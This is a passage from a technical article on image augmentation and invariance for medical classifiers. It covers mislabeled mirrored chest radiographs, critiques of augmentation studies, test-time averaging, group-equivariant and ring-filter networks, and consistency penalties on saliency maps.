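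### When the label doesn't survive

Mirroring moves a left effusion to the other side, so a mirrored copy that keeps the label "left effusion" is mislabeled. Suppose a collection has 600 left effusions and 400 right ones, and the software mirrors half of each without changing the labels. The images that now show fluid in the usual place for a left effusion are 300 original left effusions and 200 mirrored right ones. The loss is lowest when the score matches the frequency of the label, so the best score for "left effusion" on these images is 0.6. The images with fluid on the other side are 300 mirrored left effusions and 200 original right ones, so their best score is also 0.6, and the position of the fluid no longer helps the classifier tell left from right.

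On a chest radiograph, the network can also use the heart's position as a cue. It can learn to output "left" whenever the fluid is on the same side as the tip of the heart. It will then do well on ordinary radiographs and seem stable on mirrored ones, so a developer who tests only those won't notice that it outputs the wrong side for patients with situs inversus.

The repair is to transform the label together with the image. With $\tau_T$ for the change that $T$ makes to the label, the loss for each copy is

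$$\ell\big(f(Tx_i),\,\tau_T(y_i)\big)$$

For a mirror flip, $\tau_T$ swaps the left and right entries, so (left 1, right 0) becomes (left 0, right 1). An effusion on both sides keeps its labels. The swap works only if the dataset records both sides. If it records only left effusions, an image without one may still have a right effusion, which the flip would move to the left. The correct label for the mirrored image is then unknown, and the developer should drop the flip. The same applies to dextrocardia, unless someone has checked which hearts lie in the middle, because a flip moves a heart from the left to the right but leaves a central heart in place.

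Text paired with an image can also specify a side. For *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 323,562 chest radiographs by matching each image with passages from its German report, sorted into 19 concepts such as pacemaker or pneumothorax. The concepts don't depend on side, but the passages often mention one. Mirroring an image in such a dataset would pair a right-sided finding with a sentence that places it on the left. A developer would have to swap left and right in every passage, including those that only imply a side, such as a sentence about the middle lobe, which implies the right lung.

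Blurring, shrinking and cropping can remove a finding from an image while the label stays positive. Drexel and colleagues' model distinguished patients with a pneumothorax from those without, with an AUROC of 0.973 on radiographs from another hospital. Yet the peak of its heatmap lay inside the radiologists' outline in only 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that the line at the edge of the collapsed lung was almost too thin to show in a 518-pixel image, and that the model relied on context such as a chest drain. Strong blur during training would make this worse because it erases the thin line before the thicker drain, leaving the drain as the most reliable evidence for the label.

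Augmenting one class more than another creates a new shortcut. Developers often make extra copies of the rarer class to balance a dataset, as Elgendi and colleagues note. If only the COVID-19 images are tilted and mirrored, black corners and hearts on the right side predict COVID-19. All classes therefore need the same transformations, applied with the same probabilities.

### The dispute over mirrored chests

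Developers who mirror chest radiographs usually argue that it gives the network more varied data, and some report gains. In a study of 735 radiographs, Ogawa and colleagues got their best accuracy, 0.91, by combining rotation with mirroring. Even if all 735 images had been used for testing, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.93, so a setting that scored 0.90 would be practically as good. Rotation may also have produced most of the gain, since the 0.91 came from using both.

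The opposing case rests largely on two studies of COVID-19. Elgendi and colleagues trained 17 networks with each of four augmentation recipes from published papers, using three small datasets, one of 100 radiographs, one of 374, and the two combined. They scored the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses.

| Rotation | Other changes | Flip | Average coefficient |
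|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No | 0.51 |
| Up to 10° | Shifts of up to 20% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Up to 30° | None | Yes | 0.48 |
| Up to 15° | Shifts, scaling and shear (slanting the image) | Yes | 0.47 |
| Up to 90° | Strong shear, small shifts | No | 0.44 |

The researchers conclude that geometric augmentation may not be effective for detecting COVID-19. The table is weak evidence against mirror flips in particular, because no recipe consists of a flip alone and the worst recipe is the only one without a flip. In addition, the difference between the best recipe and no augmentation was not statistically significant on any of the three datasets.

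The networks may not have received mirrored chest images. The paper describes horizontal flips, but its printed settings use MATLAB's RandYReflection option, which turns images upside down. RandXReflection is the option that flips them left to right. If the researchers ran the settings as printed, the table compares upright chests with upside-down ones.

Training was also very short. With ten-fold cross-validation, the smallest dataset leaves 90 images for training, so eight passes in batches of 11 update the weights about 65 times. Augmentation mainly helps when training is long enough for a network to memorise its training images. It also makes each image harder to learn, so a short run favours training on untransformed images.

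In a further experiment in the same paper, the network DarkNet-19 classified 93.42% of 5,854 test images correctly when trained with augmentation and 97.95% without it. The augmentation did not include flips. It rotated images by up to three degrees and enlarged them by a factor of up to two, and at a factor of two only a quarter of the picture fits in the original frame. Only 58 of the test images showed COVID-19. If the task was to separate COVID-19 from everything else, as in the paper's other experiments, labelling every image negative would be correct 99.0% of the time, more often than the network was with or without augmentation.

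The radiologists on the team also gave their opinion of each transformation. They accept shifts and small rotations, since tilts of up to five degrees occur in practice, and consider equal scaling in both directions possible. They advise against shear, rotations of up to 90 degrees and flips of either kind. They object to mirror flips because a heart on the right might confuse the network. This worry is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test whether training with mirror flips has that effect.

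Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, go further and call mirror flips invalid because radiographs would never be flipped in real use. The misfiled images described earlier contradict this. Their experiment didn't include flips, so it can't settle the question. They made four copies of each of 600 radiographs: one rotated by 45 degrees, one resized to fixed non-square dimensions, one cropped and one with higher contrast. They added these 2,400 copies in stages to a dataset of about 4,300 images. Test accuracy fell by an average of 24.75% across four networks according to the paper's results section, or 19.04% according to its conclusion.

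The researchers attribute the fall to overfitting, which is possible. By the end, 600 patients' images and their copies made up about 45% of the dataset, so those patients' peculiarities had a large influence. But the paper doesn't make clear whether transformed copies also entered the test set. If they did, part of the fall may be because a chest tilted by 45 degrees is hard to classify. It is safer to divide the patients first and then augment only the training images.

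Neither study measured how often decisions changed when an image was transformed. This matters for the dispute because the most likely benefit of mirror flips is better performance on mirrored files, which can't be measured on a test set of correctly stored radiographs.

That benefit may still be too small to justify a loss elsewhere. Let $e$ be the share of files that arrive mirrored, $g$ the gain in accuracy on those files and $c$ the loss on all others. Training with flips raises overall accuracy only if

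$$e\,g > (1-e)\,c$$

Suppose training with flips raises accuracy on mirrored files by 20 percentage points. If one file in 1,000 is mirrored, flips improve overall accuracy only if they lower accuracy on ordinary files by less than about 0.02 points, a loss too small to detect with a test set of normal size. If 5% are mirrored, as might happen in a poorly kept archive, a loss of one point is acceptable.

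For labels that don't specify left or right, there is no good evidence that mirror flips harm a chest classifier, and little evidence that they help. A hospital with few mirrored files can leave flips out of training and lose almost nothing, but one with many has reason to try them if it corrects the labels and tests the result.

### Unrealistic images can still help

Both objections to mirrored chest images depend on the premise that a network should train only on images that occur in practice. Results for other transformations contradict this as a general rule.

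van der Sluijs, Bhaskhar and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays*, studied training without labels. They passed two versions of a radiograph through the same network, a ResNet-50, and trained it to predict the features of one version from those of the other. Afterwards they froze the network and trained a single layer on top of it to recognise findings. The first stage used 200,000 radiographs from the public collection MIMIC-CXR.

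The choice of augmentation changed the results by up to 18%. Cropping a random part of the image and enlarging it to full size mattered most, and every pair of augmentations that included it did better than the pairs without it. The best pair, cropping plus changes in brightness and contrast, reached an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.668 for no augmentation. When the researchers cropped only one of the two versions of each image, the best crops had a scale of 0.2 to 0.5, showing much less of the chest than the images a classifier would receive from a hospital.

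These results don't transfer directly to ordinary training with labels. A severe crop can remove a small pneumothorax, which is harmless in training without labels but would make a positive label wrong. Training without labels rewards features that stay the same across two versions of an image, so adding mirror flips would push the network to discard the difference between left and right, even if a later task depends on it. Mirror flips were not among the main transformations in this study, and the researchers measured accuracy at other hospitals, not changes in decisions when an image is transformed.

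Tupper and Gagné provide the cleanest test of single augmentations. They assembled 14 ultrasound tasks covering 11 body regions. Seven were classification tasks and seven were segmentation tasks, in which a network outlines a structure. For each augmentation, they trained on each task 30 times with different random starts, applying the augmentation to half of the images as they loaded them.

| Augmentation | Average change over seven classification tasks | Tasks that improved |
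|---|---|---|
| Rotation | +5.48% | 6 |
| Zoom | +5.47% | 7 |
| Random crop | +5.39% | 7 |
| Left-right flip | +1.68% | 5 |
| Upside-down flip | −0.38% | 3 |

The percentages are relative changes in mean average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve for each class and averages the results. Left-right flips helped on average, but much less than rotation.

Two of the tasks use the same heart images. For judging image quality, left-right flips raised the mean average precision from 0.584 to 0.597, and upside-down flips raised it to 0.587. For outlining the heart's chambers and muscle, left-right flips lowered the score from 0.299 to 0.298, and upside-down flips lowered it to 0.297. Tupper and Gagné suggest that flips create anatomically incorrect images, which matters more for outlining the heart than for judging image quality.

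The differences are too small to support much of an explanation. The quality scores each have a standard error of 0.007 or 0.008, so a gain of 0.013 could easily be chance. The outlining score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area of two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, and 1 means a perfect match. Results from a network that scores only 0.3 are weak evidence of how flips would affect a good one.

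The result is clearer for another of their tasks, identifying which of nine organs or views an image shows. Training with upside-down flips raised the score slightly, from 0.981 to 0.986, with a standard error of 0.001 for each, even though an upside-down ultrasound image is physically wrong. The extra variety may have helped make up for having data from only 31 patients.

The best augmentation also depends more on the task than on the type of image. On one set of liver scans, adding random noise improved the outlines of the liver by 2.8% but worsened the outlines of tumours by 40%. Tupper and Gagné had good results with TrivialAugment, which picks a change at random for each image and needs little tuning. A developer who uses it still has to remove any change that alters the label.

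### A light and a heavy recipe

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* compares two complete recipes on chest radiographs. A B-cos network weakens each unit's response unless the input closely matches the unit's weights. For any one image, the whole network acts as a single linear function. Multiplying each pixel by its weight in that function gives a built-in saliency map.

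| Change | Light recipe | Heavy recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | None | Half of the images |
| Shift | Up to 32 of 224 pixels | The same |
| Rotation (standard deviation) | 5° | 6° |
| Scaling, shear, perspective and brightness curve | Mild | Stronger |
| Blur | None | Half of the images |
| Fine noise | None | Half of the images |
| Coarse black and white specks | None | A tenth of the images |

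The researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and a B-cos version with both recipes and without augmentation, 15 times each. Of the two datasets, one has a single label, pneumonia, and the other, VinBigData, has 14 findings. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings in both.

| Measure | No augmentation | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: AUROC, ordinary network | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.835 |
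| Pneumonia: AUROC, B-cos | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.877 |
| Pneumonia: positive evidence inside the boxes, B-cos | 16.3% | 22.8% | 24.0% |
| 14 findings: AUROC, ordinary network | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| 14 findings: AUROC, B-cos | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.923 |
| 14 findings: sensitivity, B-cos | 38.5% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| 14 findings: positive evidence inside the boxes, B-cos | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.5% |

Augmentation made almost no difference to the ordinary network but a large difference to the B-cos version, so a recipe that works for one design may do nothing for another. The heavy recipe mirrored half of the chest images but didn't noticeably reduce either network's AUROC. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who use flips, but the recipe also included blur, noise and other changes, which could have offset any harm from flipping.

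Light augmentation moved the built-in maps closer to the disease. Compared with light augmentation, heavy augmentation improved the maps slightly for pneumonia but made them worse for the 14 findings. This may be because pneumonia can appear in either lung, while several of the other findings, such as an enlarged aorta, have a usual side. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the flip separately. All of these figures measure localisation, and the study did not compare the maps of original and transformed images.

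Sensitivity for the 14 findings fell by seven points under the heavy recipe, even though the AUROC rose slightly. The network still ranked patients at least as well, so its scores had probably dropped relative to the threshold. A developer comparing recipes should therefore choose a new threshold for each trained network.

Neither recipe includes a change specifically for side markers. A developer can black out the corners of a random share of the training images, or draw random L and R letters there, so that the letters no longer predict the label. The developer must apply either method with the same probability to every class. Random letters are unsuitable for a network that has to use the marker to identify the side. Corner masks must be small enough not to cover the tops of the lungs, where a small pneumothorax collects.

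### A procedure for choosing

The developer first makes a table with a row for each finding and a column for each transformation, and enters in each cell whether the label stays, swaps or becomes unknown. A classifier usually learns all its findings from the same images, so a single "unknown" excludes a transformation unless the software can leave that finding out of the loss for transformed copies.

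The ranges should come from real images, as they do for testing. If the hospital's radiographs tilt by up to five degrees, that is the natural range for rotation. The light B-cos recipe draws angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five degrees, so about a third of its tilts exceed five degrees. If angles were drawn evenly up to 45 degrees, the limit for the TorchXRayVision networks, almost nine in ten would exceed that range. A wider range is also worth testing as a separate setting, since unrealistic images sometimes help.

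Elgendi and colleagues observe that radiologists have no time to relabel augmented images. Radiologists can still check a sample. If a radiologist looks at 100 transformed copies of positive images and can't find the disease in ten of them, the range of transformations is too wide, at least for that finding.

The developer then trains the classifier with and without each transformation. Adding each one to an unaugmented baseline shows its effect alone, and removing each one from the full set shows whether the others provide the same benefit. With six transformations, this takes 14 training settings: the baseline, the full set, six additions and six removals. Elgendi and colleagues suggest a more thorough version, in which the developer adds a transformation to random subsets of the others and averages the improvement. Each model needs to train until its loss on separate validation images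 levels off, because training with augmentation usually takes longer.

Each setting also needs several runs. In Tupper and Gagné's image-quality task, the standard error was 0.007 over 30 runs, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.04. With five runs per setting, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.024, making a gain of 0.013 indistinguishable from noise. A developer who can do only five runs per setting should ignore differences of that size and keep the simpler recipe.

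The developer then tests every trained network on new patients, separately for each finding:

| Measurement | Images | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, sensitivity and specificity | Untouched | The cost of the augmentation in ordinary use |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Transformed | Whether the answers on such images are right |
| Decision change rate | Both versions | Whether individual patients keep their answers |
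| Aligned comparison of saliency maps | Both versions, where the network flagged the finding | Whether the evidence stays in the same place |

The decision change rate should be read alongside the accuracy figures, because a network that flags nobody has a rate of zero. Heavy augmentation can push a network toward flagging nobody by lowering its scores. For a finding labelled left or right, comparing the "left" result on the original image with the "right" result on the flipped image also reveals whether the network was trained on flipped images without swapped labels.

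The test transformations should differ a little from those used in training, because Engstrom and colleagues found that a network can adapt to one way of filling the corners that rotation leaves empty. A developer who trained with black corners can test with reflected ones, and with repeat radiographs of the same patient if the archive has them. If the decision change rate falls only for black corners, the network has adapted to how the software rotates images, and the training will do little to improve results for patients who lean during a scan.

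An augmentation can improve results for one finding and worsen them for another. Suppose training with mirror flips lowers the decision change rate on mirrored files from 9% to 3% for pneumonia, but reduces sensitivity for an enlarged aorta on ordinary radiographs from 80% to 74%. Averaging over findings could hide this loss. If mirrored files are rare, the developer should leave the flip out, because the lower sensitivity affects patients every day.

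## Building stability into the model or its output

Augmentation makes stable answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Developers who need a guarantee can average a classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of an image, or use a network whose structure forces the output to stay the same. They can also reduce instability, without removing it, by changing how the network shrinks its feature maps or by penalising inconsistent scores or saliency maps during training.

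### Averaging an image and its mirror image

With $P$ for the mirror flip, the averaged classifier is

$$g(x)=\frac{f(x)+f(Px)}{2}$$

Mirroring the input only swaps the two terms, because a second flip restores the original:

$$g(Px)=\frac{f(Px)+f(PPx)}{2}=g(x)$$

The average is therefore exactly invariant, however unstable $f$ is. By the same chain rule as in the earlier proof for invariant classifiers, its gradient is

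$$\nabla g(x)=\frac{\nabla f(x)+P\,\nabla f(Px)}{2}$$

The second term is the mirrored image's gradient map, flipped back. The gradient map of the average is thus the average of the two aligned maps, and it mirrors exactly with the image. A two-pixel example with $f(x)=x_1^2+x_2$ shows both results:

| | Image (3, 1) | Mirrored image (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 10 | 4 |
| Gradient of $f$ | (6, 1) | (2, 1) |
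| $g$ | 7 | 7 |
| Gradient of $g$ | (3.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 3.5) |

The gradient of $f$ at the mirrored image, after being flipped back, is (1, 2). The original classifier is therefore most sensitive to one pixel in the first image and to the other pixel in the second. The averaged maps do not show this difference. They also explain $g$, so software that displays them next to $f(x)$ pairs that score with an explanation of a different one.

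The flip back is essential for saliency maps because they should move with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend averaging without the flip back for explanations that should stay the same, such as a list of detected concepts. If a developer averaged the two gradients of $f$ without flipping back, both images would get the map (4, 1), which would not move when the image is mirrored.

Averaging also removes information about which side a finding is on. Suppose a patient has fluid around the left lung, and a good classifier gives the original image a "left effusion" score of 0.9 and the mirrored image 0.1. The average is 0.5. A patient with fluid on the right gets 0.1 and 0.9, which also average 0.5. The developer can fix this by averaging the "left" score of the original with the "right" score of the mirrored image, which gives 0.9 for the first patient and 0.1 for the second. There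 is no such fix for dextrocardia, where mirroring the image usually reverses the correct answer.

Even for a label that doesn't specify left or right, averaging can combine a correct answer with an incorrect one. If a patient with pneumonia scores 0.8 on the original image and 0.1 on the mirrored one, the average of 0.45 falls below a threshold of 0.5, and the classifier misses a disease it had detected in the original. Other patients may gain from averaging, so the developer has to measure sensitivity and specificity again and choose a new threshold. Averaging makes the decision change rate under mirroring zero whether or not the decisions are correct. It is useful to store both scores because a large gap between them can serve as a warning.

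The argument works for any group of exact transformations. Averaging the score over the four 90-degree turns and their mirrored versions makes it exactly invariant under all eight. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018), in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, object that this takes eight times the computation and doesn't guarantee equivariance. The second objection holds for the layers inside the network and for angles between the 90-degree steps, but not for the averaged score under these eight transformations.

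Small tilts don't form a group, so averaging over them reduces changes in the score but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose a developer averages the scores at −5, 0 and 5 degrees. If the patient leans by five degrees, the software averages the scores at 0, 5 and 10 degrees instead. Apart from interpolation effects, two of the three scores stay the same, and the average changes by a third of the difference between the scores at 10 and −5 degrees.

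### Networks with turned and mirrored filters

An equivariant network builds the symmetry into its layers. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) replaces the ordinary convolution with a group convolution, which applies each learned filter in several orientations. The group of 90-degree rotations needs four copies of each filter, and adding mirror flips makes eight. The copies share weights, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately.

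A filter that responds to brightness rising from left to right, with negative values set to zero, shows how this works for mirroring alone:

| | Row 0 5 5 5 | Mirrored row 5 5 5 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (right value minus left value) | 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Mirrored copy (left value minus right value) | 0 0 0 | 0 0 5 |
| Larger response at each position | 5 0 0 | 0 0 5 |
| Largest response in the row | 5 | 5 |

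With only the original filter, the edge would disappear from the feature map when the image is mirrored. Adding a mirrored copy of the filter produces a second feature map, and mirroring the image then swaps the two maps and mirrors each one. Taking the larger response at each position merges them into a single map that is mirrored along with the image, so the map is equivariant. Taking the largest response in the whole row also discards the position, so the result is invariant.

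A deep network should postpone merging the orientations. From the second layer on, each filter has one slice for every orientation in the previous layer. To rotate the filter by 90 degrees, the software rotates every slice and moves it to the next orientation in the stack. The network can then detect two edges that meet at a right angle, however the pair is rotated. If an earlier layer merged the orientations, the network could detect both edges but not the angle between them.

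Cohen and Welling found that a network makes more errors on randomly rotated handwritten digits when it merges filter orientations too early. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03% of the digits. A network with four filter orientations misclassified 3.21% when it merged them after every layer, and 2.28% when it merged them only at the end.

The method can help even when the symmetry holds only partly. Photographs of animals and vehicles are usually upright, yet using all eight orientations lowered the error of a 44-layer network on the CIFAR-10 collection from 9.45% to 6.46% without augmentation, and from 5.61% to 4.94% when training included mirror flips and small shifts.

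### Results on pathology slides

Veeling and colleagues applied group convolutions to slides of lymph nodes, which pathologists check for breast cancer that has spread. They cut 400 slides into 327,680 small patches and trained networks on this collection, called PatchCamelyon, to recognise patches with tumour.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned and mirrored filters | 119,000 | 89.8% | 0.963 |
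| Turned filters only | 125,000 | 89.0% | 0.945 |
| Ordinary DenseNet, trained on turned and mirrored copies | 128,000 | 88.1% | 0.951 |
| Ordinary DenseNet, no such copies | 128,000 | 87.6% | 0.955 |

The researchers conclude that rotations and reflections are both useful to build into a network, and that augmentation alone can't replace them. The result for the network with all eight orientations supports this, but the network with only rotated filters had the lowest AUROC of the four.

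On whole slides, the score measured how many tumours a network found at fixed rates of false alarms. After training on all the available slides, the equivariant network scored 84.0 and the ordinary one 81.7. After training on an eighth of them, they scored 60.7 and 55.4. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely in both comparisons. For example, the equivariant network's interval after training on all the slides runs from 75.5 to 91.5. An advantage with scarce data is plausible, since the equivariant network needn't see each pattern in every orientation, but this experiment doesn't establish one.

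Veeling and colleagues tested stability by rotating one slide region by 32 angles below 90 degrees and rotating the predictions back. The equivariant network's predictions varied less, even though its built-in rotations do not include these angles. They showed this in pictures and did not report a decision change rate.

### Angles between the built-in steps

A 3×3 filter still fits the pixel grid exactly after a 90-degree rotation. After a 45-degree rotation, its weights fall between pixels, so the software has to interpolate. A network that only uses copies of its filters rotated in 90-degree steps may respond differently to an edge at 45 degrees, and merging the copies' outputs doesn't help because none of the copies matches that angle.

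Developers can add more orientations. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues, 2020) describes pathology networks that divide a full turn into a chosen number of steps, although the guarantee covers only rotations by those steps. *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images* (2020) builds filters from smooth basic patterns, which software can compute at any angle with less error.

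*GMR-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a filter's weights depend only on their distance from its centre, so the filter consists of rings and stays the same when rotated or flipped. Because the rings are jagged on a pixel grid, the design blurs neighbouring rings into each other and removes the filter's corners.

The researchers trained several networks on PatchCamelyon without rotated images, then tested them on the stored patches and on rotated ones:

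| Network | Stored patches | Rotated patches | Memory in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.8% | 75.3% | 3.4 GB |
| Group convolution | 86.4% | 78.7% | 22.8 GB |
| Steerable filters | 85.4% | 82.6% | 20.9 GB |
| Ring filters | 85.9% | 84.9% | 6.2 GB |

The memory figures come from training on another pathology collection. The group-convolution network lost almost eight points under rotation, which shows that its guarantee for 90-degree rotations protects it little at other angles. It also lost a point on mirrored patches, where an exactly mirror-invariant network would lose nothing. One possible reason is that networks often shrink their feature maps by skipping positions. If a flip changes which positions the network keeps, the skipping breaks the symmetry that the filters preserve.

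This matters for saliency maps too. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw the gradients lose their equivariance in a network designed to be equivariant. Its structure favoured symmetry, but training could weaken it.

### Why chest radiographs are a harder case

Tissue on a slide has no correct orientation, and a single cell can be rotated independently of its neighbours. Rotating the whole image during training can't reproduce this, but rotated filters can handle it because they act locally. Slides are still a focus of recent designs, including *Equi-ViT* (2026), a rotation-equivariant vision transformer, and *Equivariant Imaging Biomarkers for Robust Unsupervised Segmentation of Histopathology* (2025), which outlines structures without labelled examples.

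In a chest image, the height at which fluid or air collects is useful evidence. A network that treats all four 90-degree rotations alike loses that evidence in exchange for stability under rotation, although hospitals can usually turn the images upright. A mirror-invariant network loses information about which side a finding is on, as averaging does. A developer who wants only mirror symmetry can keep the outputs of the network's two mirrored halves separate and use them as the "left" and "right" scores, which swap when the image is mirrored.

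*SRE-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the ring filters on 16 tasks from MedMNIST v2, including children's chest radiographs with and without pneumonia. The rotated images covered the circle in steps of ten degrees, and the flipped ones included both left-right and upside-down flips. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Images | ResNet-18: stored | Rotated | Flipped | Ring filters: stored | Rotated | Flipped |
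|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia radiographs | 93.3 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| Pathology | 89.5 | 80.2 | 89.4 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 82.2 |
| Skin lesions | 78.8 | 64.5 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| Retinal OCT | 76.4 | 33.5 | 51.6 | 76.8 | 52.2 | 76.8 |

Flipping the pneumonia radiographs lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 20.2 points, so on average across the flipped copies, at least a fifth of its decisions must have changed. The result doesn't separate mirrored chests from upside-down ones, which hospitals hardly ever see. Ring filters removed the loss but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the images as stored, which are nearly all the images a clinic has.

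The comparison also favours the ring filters because Du and colleagues trained all the networks without augmentation by rotated or flipped copies, to isolate the effect of the design. A developer needs to know whether ring filters do better than an ordinary network trained with sensible augmentation, and the experiment doesn't test that.

In the pathology row, the ordinary network was already stable under flips, and ring filters lowered accuracy on stored images by 7.3 points. Ring filters can't detect the direction of an edge, and the edges that outline a cell have directions even when the slide as a whole has none. Accuracy fell further on 3D scans of organs in a standard position, from 95.7% to 74.8%.

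Stable accuracy can also be misleading. On a second set of chest radiographs, with 14 possible findings, the ring-filter network scored 94.8% on all three versions, and the ordinary network scored between 94.3% and 94.5%. Most findings are absent from most radiographs, so a network that always predicts "absent" would probably score about as well and be perfectly stable.

### Smoother shrinking for small shifts

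To reduce aliasing, *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* blurs each feature map before shrinking it. For the earlier row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, the software takes the larger value at every position, blurs the result with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and only then discards every other value. If the pattern repeats beyond the edges, the outputs are:

| | Without blur | With blur |
|---|---|---|
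| Original | 0 1 0 1 | 0.5 1 0.5 1 |
| Shifted by one position | 1 1 1 1 | 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 |

Both blurred rows average 0.75, but a later layer can still produce different outputs from them. If it subtracts 0.75 and sets negative values to zero, the original row becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the shifted row becomes all zeros. Azulay and Weiss give this kind of effect as the reason blurring helps less than expected in deep networks. On images unlike those in training, a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction up to 20% of the time. Blurring may therefore help least for patients with unusual anatomy.

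*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) replaces the fixed choice of positions with one that depends on the image. The network compares the possible sets of positions and keeps the set with the strongest values, which in the example is 1 1 1 1 for both rows. The guarantee is exact for shifts that wrap around the frame. The researchers used such shifts in their tests on everyday photographs to avoid border effects. Real shifts don't wrap around, so some instability can remain.

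### Penalising inconsistent scores and maps

Developers can also keep an ordinary network and add a penalty to its training loss. For logits, it can be

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(z(Tx)-z(x)\big)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. For the earlier radiograph with a logit of 4 when upright and 2 when tilted, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.4, about three times the ordinary loss on the tilted copy. Too strong a penalty is harmful, because a network that gives every patient the same score pays nothing.

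A penalty on the saliency maps uses the aligned comparison:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(M(Tx),\,T\,M(x)\big)\Big)$$

For the two-pixel function above, the maps to compare are (2, 1) and (1, 6). Their cosine similarity is 0.59, so the penalty is $0.41\lambda$. A network could avoid this penalty by producing a symmetric blob in the middle of every saliency map, which a mirror flip leaves unchanged.

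The brain MRI study by Akter and colleagues used a version that discourages this. It compares the map of each transformed image with its own transformed original map and with the maps of the other images in the batch:

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$'s transformed original map and the map of transformed image $j$, and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. In a batch of 16 images, if the two maps in a pair agree perfectly but have a similarity of 0.5 to all the others, the loss is 1.87. If the similarity to the others drops to 0, the loss falls to 1.11. Training therefore also rewards different maps for different patients, even if their tumours are in the same place.

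The transformations raise another doubt, because a crop could leave out the whole tumour. The software cropped the scans to as little as 8% of their area before flipping some of them, and the penalty still applied if the maps did not match.

The better localisation described earlier came without a consistent gain in faithfulness, even within one tumour type. For meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41, but the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90.

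### How a map can improve while the evidence stays the same

A cell in a network's last feature map draws on a large part of the image, often nearly all of it. The cell over the lung can therefore carry a signal that came from the side marker. Suppose a simplified map has only two cells, one over the lung and one over the corner, and the marker provides all the evidence:

| | Lung cell | Corner cell | Mean of the map | Mean with the marker covered |
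|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the penalty | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Training with the penalty could make earlier layers pass the marker's signal to the feature-map cell over the lung. The Grad-CAM map would then highlight the lung and could move correctly with the image, while the score would depend on the marker exactly as before. Developers can detect this dependence by covering the marker in the image, but not by comparing maps. Those who use a map in training should therefore check the result with occlusion or another method that the training didn't use.

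Jiao and colleagues try to avoid the problem by replacing Grad-CAM with a search based on the network's output. The search divides an image into regions and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the region that most strengthens the prediction according to a combined score. It stops when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. The penalty applies if the search would choose a different region at any step for a mirrored copy. The method uses only images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a fairly small area.

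The tests used everyday photographs, not medical images. For a vision transformer on 100 classes, the stability of the saliency maps under mirror flips rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. The insertion score improved from 0.45 to 0.68, and the deletion score improved from 0.14 to 0.05 (lower is better). Two older penalties based on gradient maps left stability at 0.13 and 0.14.

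Part of the gain in stability may come from smaller regions, since the average region shrank from 55% of the image to 31%. The stability score is the overlap of the two selected regions, with a deduction if together they cover more than two thirds of the image. Randomly placed regions would score about 0.08 at the larger size and 0.18 at the smaller, a rise of 0.10 without any better match between the two images. The 31% figure is uncertain because other tables in the preprint give 24% and 37% for what appears to be the same network.

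The same search supplied both the training targets and the measurements. Training rewards the network for reaching a high score from a few regions, which is close to what the insertion score measures. With an independent gradient method, the share of maps pointing at the object changed little, from 86.6% to 86.4%.

Predictions improved much less than saliency maps did. Averaged over crops, rotations, slanted views and rescaling, accuracy rose by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The ConvNeXt became slightly less accurate on crops and rotations. A hospital that wants stable decisions would gain little from improvements of this size, even if they carried over to radiographs.

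A hospital that buys a finished classifier can usually apply only averaging, because the other methods require changing or retraining the network.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Suitable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of image and mirror image | Exact under mirror flips | Two runs per image; labels with a side need swapping | Chest radiographs and retinal images, for labels that survive mirroring |
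| Average over eight turns and flips | Exact under those eight | Eight runs per image | Pathology slides, skin close-ups |
| Average over small tilts | None, but usually smaller changes | One run per tilt; some blur | Chest radiographs and other upright images |
| Group convolution | Exact under built-in turns and flips, if the shrinking steps keep the symmetry | Retraining; several times the memory | Pathology slides, skin close-ups |
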